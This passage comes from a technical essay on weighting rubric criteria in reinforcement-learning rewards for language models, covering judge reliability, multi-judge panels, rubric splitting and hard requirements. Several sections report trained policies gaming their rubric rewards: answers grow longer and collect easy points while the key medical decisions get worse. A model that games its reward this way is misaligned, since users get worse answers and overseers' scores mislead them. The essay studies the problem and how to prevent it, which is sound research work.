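Neither assumption fits a policy trained on a rubric. The policy can improve on one criterion without improving on another, and standard training raises the average reward without penalising its variance. If the risk aversion in Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula is zero, the denominator becomes 1 and error variance no longer matters, but displacement still does. Their result about the builder also holds if the builder is indifferent to risk. The neglect argument therefore applies to policies better than the precision argument does.

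### When leaving out a quality drives it down

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a version of the neglect argument for AI systems. In their model, people value several attributes of the world, but the system's objective includes only some of them. For example, a recommender system may affect ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, while its objective counts only revenue and engagement.

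"Consequences of Misaligned AI" (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) shows that if optimisation settles at a final state, every attribute missing from the objective ends up at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the system could lower a missing attribute slightly, use the freed resources to raise an included one, and get a higher score. The result assumes that all attributes draw on a shared, limited resource, that the objective rises with every attribute it includes, and that the system optimises completely.

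People are not necessarily worse off at that point, since the gains may outweigh the losses. A second theorem gives conditions under which the loss can be arbitrarily large. A missing attribute must be able to fall far enough, and any sufficiently extreme change must be either impossible or undesirable. This typically holds when further gains in an attribute bring less and less benefit or require giving up more and more of the others. In the recommender example, people benefit at first and lose only as optimisation continues.

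The first theorem applies when a gate permanently removes a criterion, but not when the criterion keeps a small positive weight. With a small weight, the policy may still sacrifice much of the criterion, but the theorem does not imply that the criterion will fall to its minimum. The gate in *RAR²* is an intermediate case because it may drop a criterion from some updates but not others.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider which attributes to include when the objective cannot cover everything. If the system wastes nothing, small improvements in the objective from the current state will benefit people when the objective contains the attributes that bring the most benefit per unit of resource. Reliability doesn't affect this choice, but only because the model assumes perfect measurement.

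### Neglect in trained policies

In two training experiments, models neglected important criteria even without reliability weighting. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on medical rubrics with the usual weighted sum. Its score on HealthBench's detailed rubrics rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate physician-written criteria for whether an answer gets the key decision right fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The answers became four times as long, and one mentioned calling emergency services only after more than 2,000 characters.

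The researchers explain this by how little effort it takes to satisfy easy criteria. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how the reward changed. Naming a specific item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, no more than the change from a harmless paraphrase.

The decline occurred even though nobody had reduced a criterion's weight for being unreliable, so avoiding reliability weighting does not guarantee that a policy will attend to what matters. Neither changing the weights nor shortening the answers prevented the decline. A stronger penalty for moving away from the original model helped only once it stopped the policy from learning. This penalty is probably the closest equivalent to Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice to weaken the incentive for measured work. Giving credit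 only when a whole group of related criteria was satisfied recovered about a third of the loss without changing the criteria.

Mahmoud and colleagues found a similar pattern even with a strong training judge. On a seven-point scale, the completeness of medical answers rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubric weight was on criteria that reward including something, and less than 9% on criteria that check for errors or unwanted content. This fits the neglect argument, but the researchers did not test it by varying these shares.

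The experiments show that policies neglect qualities that earn little reward, whatever the reason, but neither experiment supports the whole objection. Conciseness, for instance, is not especially hard to judge, so the rubrics could have rewarded it more.

### Doctors paid by results

Pay for British family doctors provides a well-measured human comparison. Under a scheme introduced in 2004, practices earned 20 to 25% of their income by meeting more than 150 indicators, such as recording patients' blood pressure. Ho, Mercer and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme*, reviewed 30 studies of the scheme. These are the median differences from what earlier trends predicted, in percentage points:

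| Indicators | After one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|
| Payment introduced | +6.1 | +0.7 |
| Never paid | 0.0 | −1.9 |
| Never paid, simple tasks only | +0.3 | −4.3 |
| Payment withdrawn | −10.7 | −12.8 |

Unpaid care declined, but only slightly and after a delay. All 19 never-paid indicators come from a single study, and those for treatments hardly changed (−0.2 points after three years). Patients also reported slightly worse continuity of care. But some studies found "halo effects", in which practices also improved an activity, such as advice on quitting smoking, for patients the payments did not cover.

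The figures are probably weak evidence about care that is truly hard to measure, since researchers could track even the unpaid indicators. Professional standards may also have limited how much doctors neglected unpaid care, and a policy can change much more in training than a doctor does in three years.

The figures for withdrawn payments suggest that removing criteria during training may be risky. Where the studies covered similar indicators, quality fell more after payments were withdrawn than it had risen after they were introduced. Some of the fall may have occurred because doctors recorded less of what they did.

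The payments did not follow importance either. *Incentive payments are not related to expected health gain* examined 28 indicators in the same scheme and found no relationship between payment and expected health gain. An important quality can therefore receive too little weight even when nobody considers reliability.

### What else could protect the quality

A related criterion can protect a neglected one if improving the first also improves the second, as in the halo effects. But in the medical experiment, the detailed criteria did not protect the key decisions.

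A developer could also reward overall preference, meaning which of two answers a judge finds better as a whole. In the experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, judges with the rubric preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts. Judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts, so they detected the decline.

This protection depends on the judge. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two AI judges without a rubric both preferred the untrained model in medicine, but in science one preferred it in 1.2% of comparisons and the other in 90.3%.

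People's overall preferences can also be very noisy. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), annotators preferred the higher-quality output in 66.9% of comparisons, and two annotations agreed 55.3% of the time. With chance agreement at 50%, kappa is only 0.11. Multiplying the weight of the overall-preference component by kappa would remove almost nine-tenths of it, even though that component was supposed to protect everything else.

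Yet these preferences are still useful. If annotators' errors are independent, a majority of nine would choose the better output about 86% of the time. A developer who relies on overall preference as a backstop should therefore collect more judgments or exempt it from reliability weighting.

### What full weight cannot do

Defenders of reliability weighting can agree that neglecting hard-to-judge criteria is dangerous but doubt that giving those criteria full weight prevents it. Scores that carry no information only add noise, whatever their weight. If the judge rewards the wrong feature, a larger weight makes the policy learn that feature faster.

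Mahmoud and colleagues trained policies with the same rubrics but either a weak or a strong judge, then compared overall quality without a rubric. In medicine, quality fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively. Poor judging therefore seems to have caused much of the decline, and keeping the weights unchanged did not prevent it.

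A precise-looking score can also mislead the developer. In the running example, 60% of the variation in the advice scores is noise, but a developer who sees a weight of 0.7 may think the reward mostly measures sound advice. A developer who drops the criterion at least knows that the reward does not cover it and may check it another way.

These are good reasons to drop scores that contain almost no valid information, but much weaker reasons to drop a score that is noisy yet right on average.

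### An exemption for the most important criteria

*RAR²* concedes part of the objection by exempting criteria with a weight of at least 8 from the gate. It also allows developers to protect criteria "for normative reasons". In *PRBench* (2025), one of the benchmarks it uses, weights of 8 to 10 mean "Critically Important" and apply to criteria that an answer must meet to address the prompt adequately. The gate therefore uses reliability to choose only among less important criteria.

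The researchers did not test the gate without this exemption, so the exemption's contribution is unknown. At the strictest threshold they tested, scores fell below those without a gate even though the exemption still applied, so removing too many criteria of moderate importance can also do harm. At the standard threshold, experts usually preferred the answers of the policy trained with the gate, which suggests that the gate did not cause serious neglect.

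The exemption also has drawbacks. A critical criterion keeps its full weight even if its scores are mostly noise, and a criterion with a weight of 7 is not exempt. The rule therefore depends on the importance weights being well chosen.

### When the objection holds

The objection is a good reason not to use reliability weighting for a criterion when all of these conditions hold:

- The criterion is important, and its reliability on the policy's current answers is well below the rubric's importance-weighted average.
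- The method removes the criterion or leaves it with only a small part of its weight.
- The policy can score better elsewhere by doing worse on this quality, and training lasts long enough for it to learn this.
- No other component of the reward reliably falls when the quality gets worse.
- The criterion's true score still rises with the quality, so that keeping its weight would help.

In the running example, multiplying the weight of advice by 0.4 meets the first condition but not really the second, because advice keeps about half the total weight. A gate that requires a reliability of 0.5 from a single score meets both.

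## Ways to improve a hard criterion without lowering its weight

When an important criterion has noisy scores, giving it full weight adds noise to the reward, but reducing its weight may lead the policy to neglect the quality it measures. Making the scores more reliable avoids this tradeoff. This takes more work than changing a weight, but in the running example, even collecting a second judgment of each answer's advice improves the composite more than reweighting can.

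### More judgments of the same answer

The Spearman–Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published independently in 1910, gives the reliability of an average of n judgments when a single judgment has a reliability of r:

reliability of the average = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Averaging the scores of n raters divides the variance of the random error by n and leaves the true differences between answers unchanged. For "advice is sound", where a single rater's reliability is 0.4, using five raters raises the reliability to 5 × 0.4 / (1 + 4 × 0.4), or 0.77.

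The error variance of the advice score falls from 1.5 to 0.3. With the importance weights unchanged, the composite's error variance is then 0.3² × 0.11 + 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.157, down from 0.745. Its true variance is still 0.58, so its correlation with the target composite is √(0.58 / 0.737) = 0.89. These are the results for different numbers of raters, with one judgment of format and uncorrelated true scores:

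| Judgments of advice | Reliability of their average | Correlation with target, importance weights | Correlation with target, importance × reliability | Pairs in the wrong order, importance weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 27% |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 22% |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 19% |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 15% |

Collecting more judgments removes most of the benefit of reweighting, which raises the correlation by 0.03 with one judgment but by less than 0.002 with five.

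Each additional judgment helps less than the last. Raising the reliability of the advice criterion to 0.9, the level of the format criterion, would take 14 raters. In *RAR^2*, going from five verdicts to seven made almost no difference to the scores but required 40% more judge calls. Judge calls can run in parallel, which saves time but doesn't reduce their cost. The method lengthened training by less than 3%, but this figure may not include the extra judging, because the comparison method in the main experiments also averaged repeated verdicts.

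In training, a developer can spend the same money on judging new answers instead of judging the same answers again. By a rough calculation, if writing an answer costs as much as judging it, judging the advice in each answer once gives the least noisy training step. If writing costs ten times as much, about four judgments per answer are best. Repeated judgments are most useful when the scores of particular answers matter, such as when a developer picks the best of 16 answers.

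### Where extra judgments help most

An extra judgment on a criterion that already has n judgments reduces the composite's error variance by

(importance weight)² × error variance / (n × (n + 1))

In the running example, a second judgment of advice reduces the error in the total by 0.37, and a second judgment of format reduces it by 0.005. Advice should get 12 judgments before format gets a second one. As in Lord and Woodbury's rule for testing time, effort should go to criteria that are both important and noisy, because a criterion adds little error to the total if it hardly matters or if raters score it almost perfectly.

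*LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (Saha, Wagde and Kveton, 2026) presents a method for dividing a fixed number of judge calls among answers. The judge first scores every answer a few times to estimate how much each answer's scores vary. Each further call goes to the answer with the highest ratio of estimated score variance to that answer's calls so far, with some allowance for uncertainty in the estimate. In tests that included HelpSteer2, the method needed about half as many calls as the closest practical alternative to reach the same worst-case error.

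The method minimises the largest error on any answer, so it allocates calls to answers in proportion to their error variance and ignores importance. For a weighted reward, a developer would have to apply the rule above to each combination of answer and criterion. *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* (2026) extends the problem to several judges with different prices and error variances. If their errors are independent and unbiased, a judge that costs a tenth as much is better value as long as its error variance is less than ten times as large.

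### Errors that judges share

Repeating a judgment removes only random error, so it cannot correct a judge that mistakes length for soundness. Using different judges helps to the extent that they make different mistakes.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine AI judges from seven model families on three sets of language-inference questions, such as whether one sentence follows from another. Each question had labels from 100 people. The judges often made mistakes on the same questions, with average correlations of 0.33 to 0.39 between their errors. The number of independent judges that such a panel is worth is

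effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × c)

where c is the average correlation between errors. Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 are worth about 2.2 independent ones, and no number of them could be worth more than 2.6. The panel was 0.2 percentage points more accurate than its best member on one set and 6.5 and 2.5 points less accurate on the others. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap to what independent judges would have achieved. For human annotators, the effective number was 4.0 to 5.8.

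Suppose AI judges scored advice in the running example with the same error variance as people, but with errors that correlated at 0.39. Five judges would raise the composite's correlation with the target to 0.77 instead of 0.89, and an unlimited number would raise it to only 0.81. Adding judges would still be better than reweighting, but the Spearman–Brown formula would greatly overestimate the benefit.

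Larger panels have the same problem. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that 32 judges were worth only about two independent votes. The choice of judges made more difference than their number. In panels of five or seven, replacing at most two of the most accurate judges with less accurate but less similar ones raised a measure of diversity by 25 to 56% and slightly improved the panel's accuracy. A developer should therefore look for judges that make different mistakes and include some people, instead of just adding the next-best model.

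### Splitting or rewriting a vague criterion

A criterion such as "advice is sound" requires several judgments at once. A rater has to decide whether the treatment fits the likely cause, whether the dose is safe, and whether the answer warns about interactions with other drugs. Raters who notice the same facts may still disagree because they balance them differently. *Prosa* (Malaquias Jr. et al., 2026) argues that a score that combines many considerations is harder to reproduce, and that a verdict on a single point is easier to give.

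When a developer splits a criterion into parts, the parts should share its original weight. If a criterion with a weight of 0.7 becomes four parts that each have a weight of 0.7, its total weight quadruples.

*Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling for Open-ended Tasks* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed test of splitting, using a method called recursive rubric decomposition. A language model reads eight sample answers to a prompt and writes a first set of criteria. If more than two of the answers meet a criterion, the model splits it into narrower ones. The method discards criteria that overlap with others or that favour a weaker model's answers over a stronger model's. It stops splitting after rejecting a set number of proposals, then reduces the weight of criteria that largely repeat each other. The average number of criteria grew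 from 7.4 to about 20.

The researchers tested how often GPT-4o, as the judge, picked the better of two answers. JudgeBench has 350 pairs of answers to difficult questions, and PPE has about 10,000 pairs with human preferences:

| What the judge used | JudgeBench | PPE |
|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 55.6% | 67.1% |
| Rubric written from the prompt alone | 42.9% | 55.2% |
| Rubric written after reading sample answers | 66.8% | 64.7% |
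| Split and filtered rubric, equal weights | 70.0% | 71.2% |
| Split and filtered rubric, weights adjusted for overlap | 73.3% | 73.7% |

On JudgeBench, most of the improvement over no rubric came from reading sample answers. Splitting and filtering added 3.2 points, which could be chance with only 350 pairs. On PPE they added 6.5 points, which is much stronger evidence that they help. The quality of the sample answers also mattered. When all of them came from GPT-4o, the equally weighted rubric reached only 57.4% on JudgeBench.

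Using the rubrics as rewards also raised a 4-billion-parameter policy's score on a general test from 77.9% to 82.8%. Training on the unsplit rubrics raised it to 79.2%.

These results are only indirect evidence about reliability, because the method splits criteria that too many answers meet rather than criteria that raters dispute. Narrower criteria can still raise reliability by revealing real differences between answers that all passed the broad one. But nearly tripling the number of criteria also nearly triples the number of verdicts each answer needs. With that many verdicts, a developer could instead judge each original criterion almost three times, which would raise a reliability of 0.40 to nearly 0.67.

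The filter that favours the stronger model could also remove useful criteria. Shen and colleagues warn that people sometimes prefer more caution or brevity than the stronger model shows, and they recommend replacing or switching off the filter in such areas, which probably include medical advice.

If a criterion asks about only one thing but raters read it differently, rewriting it takes less work than splitting it, and a single rewrite benefits every later judgment. The new wording should be tested for accuracy as well as agreement, since a rule can lead all raters to the same wrong answer. A developer could have raters score the same answers with the old and new wording, then check which set of scores is closer to the verdicts of experts who had more time.

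### When the parts replace the whole

An answer can pass every part of a split criterion and still give bad advice. It may recommend a suitable drug at a safe dose and list its interactions, yet miss that the patient needs surgery. If the reward includes only the parts, it doesn't penalize this omission.

The policy that Mahmoud and colleagues trained went wrong in much the same way, since its answers became more complete but less accurate. Very narrow criteria may also capture accidental features of the sample answers, such as a turn of phrase, instead of anything people value. Shen and colleagues call this risk over-decomposition.

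A developer can keep the original question in the reward and divide the weight of 0.7 between it and the parts. The noisy overall verdict then still penalises failures that the parts miss. If the scores on the parts keep rising during training but the overall verdict does not improve, the parts no longer represent the original question.

### Supplying missing information

Adding raters does not help when they disagree because the conversation omits a fact. Borgohain and Mariathas measured the effect of such gaps in HealthBench, using labels that physicians had assigned to the prompts in a separate process.

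The odds that physicians disagreed (the share of cases with disagreement divided by the share without) were 2.55 times as high for prompts with missing context or ambiguous phrasing as for prompts with no uncertainty (95% confidence interval 2.13 to 3.06). For prompts with genuine medical uncertainty, the ratio was 1.01 (0.82 to 1.25). Physicians can apparently agree on whether an answer handles an open medical question well if they know the facts of the case.

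Missing information explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, but supplying it could help more than that figure suggests. If disagreement on the affected prompts fell to the rate for prompts with no uncertainty, the overall rate in these 8,526 cases would fall from about 19% to 13%, a reduction of nearly a third. This estimate assumes that the missing information causes the extra disagreement. But prompts that lack context probably also have different criteria, such as whether the answer asks for more information, and those may be harder to judge anyway.

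The developer can add the missing fact to the prompt, but this changes what the policy learns. Real users often leave things out, and a policy that trains only on complete questions gets no practice in noticing gaps. The developer can instead leave the prompt alone and tell raters how to treat the gap. For example, raters could be told to pass the ibuprofen answer only if it asks or warns about kidney disease. Either repair takes one edit per prompt and improves every later judgment of answers to that prompt.

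### Combining judges by confidence and disagreement

Averaging treats all judges alike, even if one is unsure or two contradict each other. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, developed a method called RaRE to use this information in training. Two AI judges read the whole rubric and rate each answer from 1 to 5. Instead of using only the number a judge writes, RaRE uses the probability that the judge assigns to each of the five ratings. From these it calculates an expected rating and a variance, and each judge's confidence is

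confidence = 1 / (1 + variance of the rating)

Suppose one judge gives 90% probability to a rating of 4 and 10% to a 5, while another is evenly split between 2 and 4. Their expected ratings are 4.1 and 3.0, and their confidences are 0.92 and 0.50. The confidence-weighted average is 3.71, compared with 3.55 for the plain average.

The second rule keeps disputed answers from affecting the policy. In the medical experiments, if the judges' ratings of an answer differed by more than 30% of the scale's range (1.2 points), RaRE replaced the answer's reward with the mean reward of the undisputed answers in its group, which made its credit zero.

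These are the HealthBench scores of a 4-billion-parameter policy, which scored 0.257 before training:

| Judges | How the reward combined them | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | One judge | 0.296 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | One judge | 0.338 |
| GPT-4o mini | One judge | 0.339 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | Plain average | 0.307 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | Plain average without disputed answers | 0.347 |
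| DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini | Confidence weights | 0.330 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini | Confidence weights without disputed answers | 0.364 |

The plain average did worse than DeepSeek alone, so adding a weaker judge made the results worse. The full method beat the best of five single judges, and it still ranked first when a model from another family graded the answers. On science questions, it scored 0.412 against 0.406 for the best single judge, but the difference was not statistically significant.

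The size of the medical gain is uncertain. The confidence intervals account for the choice of test questions but not for variation between training runs, and small changes in the threshold had large effects. On half of the test questions, the score was 0.365 with a threshold of 30%, 0.337 with 35% and 0.235 with 25%. Calculating confidence from the probability of the most likely rating instead left the policy worse than before training.

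The disputes were systematic. In later runs with GPT-4o mini and a newer DeepSeek model, RaRE excluded about a quarter of the answers, and GPT-4o mini had given the higher rating in 99.61% of those excluded. One answer contradicted an essential criterion about whether a child may refuse to donate bone marrow, yet GPT-4o mini rated it 4.99, while DeepSeek rated it 1.96.

Excluding this answer kept the lenient verdict from influencing the policy but also discarded the correct one. Confidence weights would not have solved the problem, since an expected rating of 4.99 means the judge was almost certain. A developer could first subtract each judge's average rating, so that a constant difference in strictness doesn't count as disagreement, then send the remaining disputes to a person. Liu and colleagues warn that the rule may exclude answers in which only one judge noticed a safety problem.

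Judging one training run with RaRE cost $4.46, compared with $18.42 with GPT-4o as the single judge, and the GPT-4o run scored lower. RaRE weights judges and excludes answers, but it does not weight criteria. Each judge gives one rating for the whole rubric, so a criterion such as "advice is sound" has no separate weight to protect. The same idea could work for each criterion separately, using confidence to combine the judges' ratings and importance to set the criterion's weight, but the researchers did not test this.

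### Minimum weights and hard requirements

If a developer reweights before the repairs are complete, a minimum weight can limit the damage. Suppose the reliability of advice in the running example is only 0.1. Multiplying by reliability leaves advice with 21% of the total weight, and under the simple training model from earlier, the resulting gain is 61% of what importance weights would produce. Requiring advice to keep at least half the total weight raises this to 93%.

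Using the minimum makes the composite a worse estimate of quality, lowering its correlation with the target from 0.47 to 0.39. The minimum is therefore better suited to a training reward than to a score for choosing between finished answers.

If an answer fails a hard requirement, its reward is zero or capped at a low value, however well it does elsewhere. This suits failures that nothing can make up for, such as recommending a lethal dose, but it makes judging errors do more damage. If a judge wrongly fails 20% of good answers, those answers lose most or all of their reward. Taking the majority verdict of five independent judgments reduces the error rate to about 6%, so a developer should make the judgments more reliable before making the requirement hard.

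Hard requirements can also stop learning, because GRPO gets no training signal from a group in which every answer scores zero. A large deduction preserves the other differences between answers and still penalizes failure heavily. A gradual reduction also worked better for Lv and colleagues.

ProRubric, the method in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, gives credit for a set of related criteria only if an answer meets all of them. This prevents a policy from collecting points for the easy criteria alone, and nobody has to specify which criteria depend on which. But the judge's errors accumulate. If a set has four criteria and the judge passes a good answer on each with a probability of 90%, the answer earns the credit only 66% of the time. Taking the majority of five independent verdicts on each criterion would raise this to 97%.

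### Reporting the hard criterion separately

A total score can rise while the advice gets worse, so a developer should also track the advice score separately, using judges that do not supply the training reward. Low reliability matters much less here because the developer needs only the average over many answers.

In the running example, the true scores have a standard deviation of 1, and judging 400 answers once each gives an average with a standard error of 0.08. Comparing two such averages would usually reveal a change of about a quarter of a standard deviation or more. Judging 80 answers five times each takes the same number of judgments but gives a standard error of 0.13. For monitoring, judging more answers is therefore better than judging the same ones repeatedly.

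### Matching the response to the cause

| Why the scores are unreliable | What to do | What to do with the weight |
|---|---|---|
| Careful raters make random mistakes | Collect more judgments, especially if the criterion is important | Keep it |
| Some raters are careless | Replace them and discard their scores | Keep it |
| The wording is vague or covers several questions | Rewrite or split the criterion, and keep an overall verdict | Lower it only until the new version is ready |
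| Raters lack a fact about the case | Supply the fact or tell raters how to treat the gap | Keep it |
| Few raters have the necessary expertise | Recruit experts or give their verdicts more influence | Keep it |
| Judges differ in strictness | Adjust for each judge's average and review the remaining disputes | Keep it |
| Nearly all answers pass | Test the raters on answers that contain failures | Keep it, especially for safety rules |
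| Raters hold different values | Decide which standard applies, or reward answers that present both views | Set it by that decision, not by reliability |
| Random error remains, no more judgments are available, and the scores will only be used to choose between answers | Estimate the reliability on similar answers | Multiply it by reliability |
| A minor criterion is very noisy | Do not spend more on judging it | Lower it or drop the criterion |
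| The scores contain almost no information even after repairs | Check the quality in another way outside the reward | Drop the criterion |
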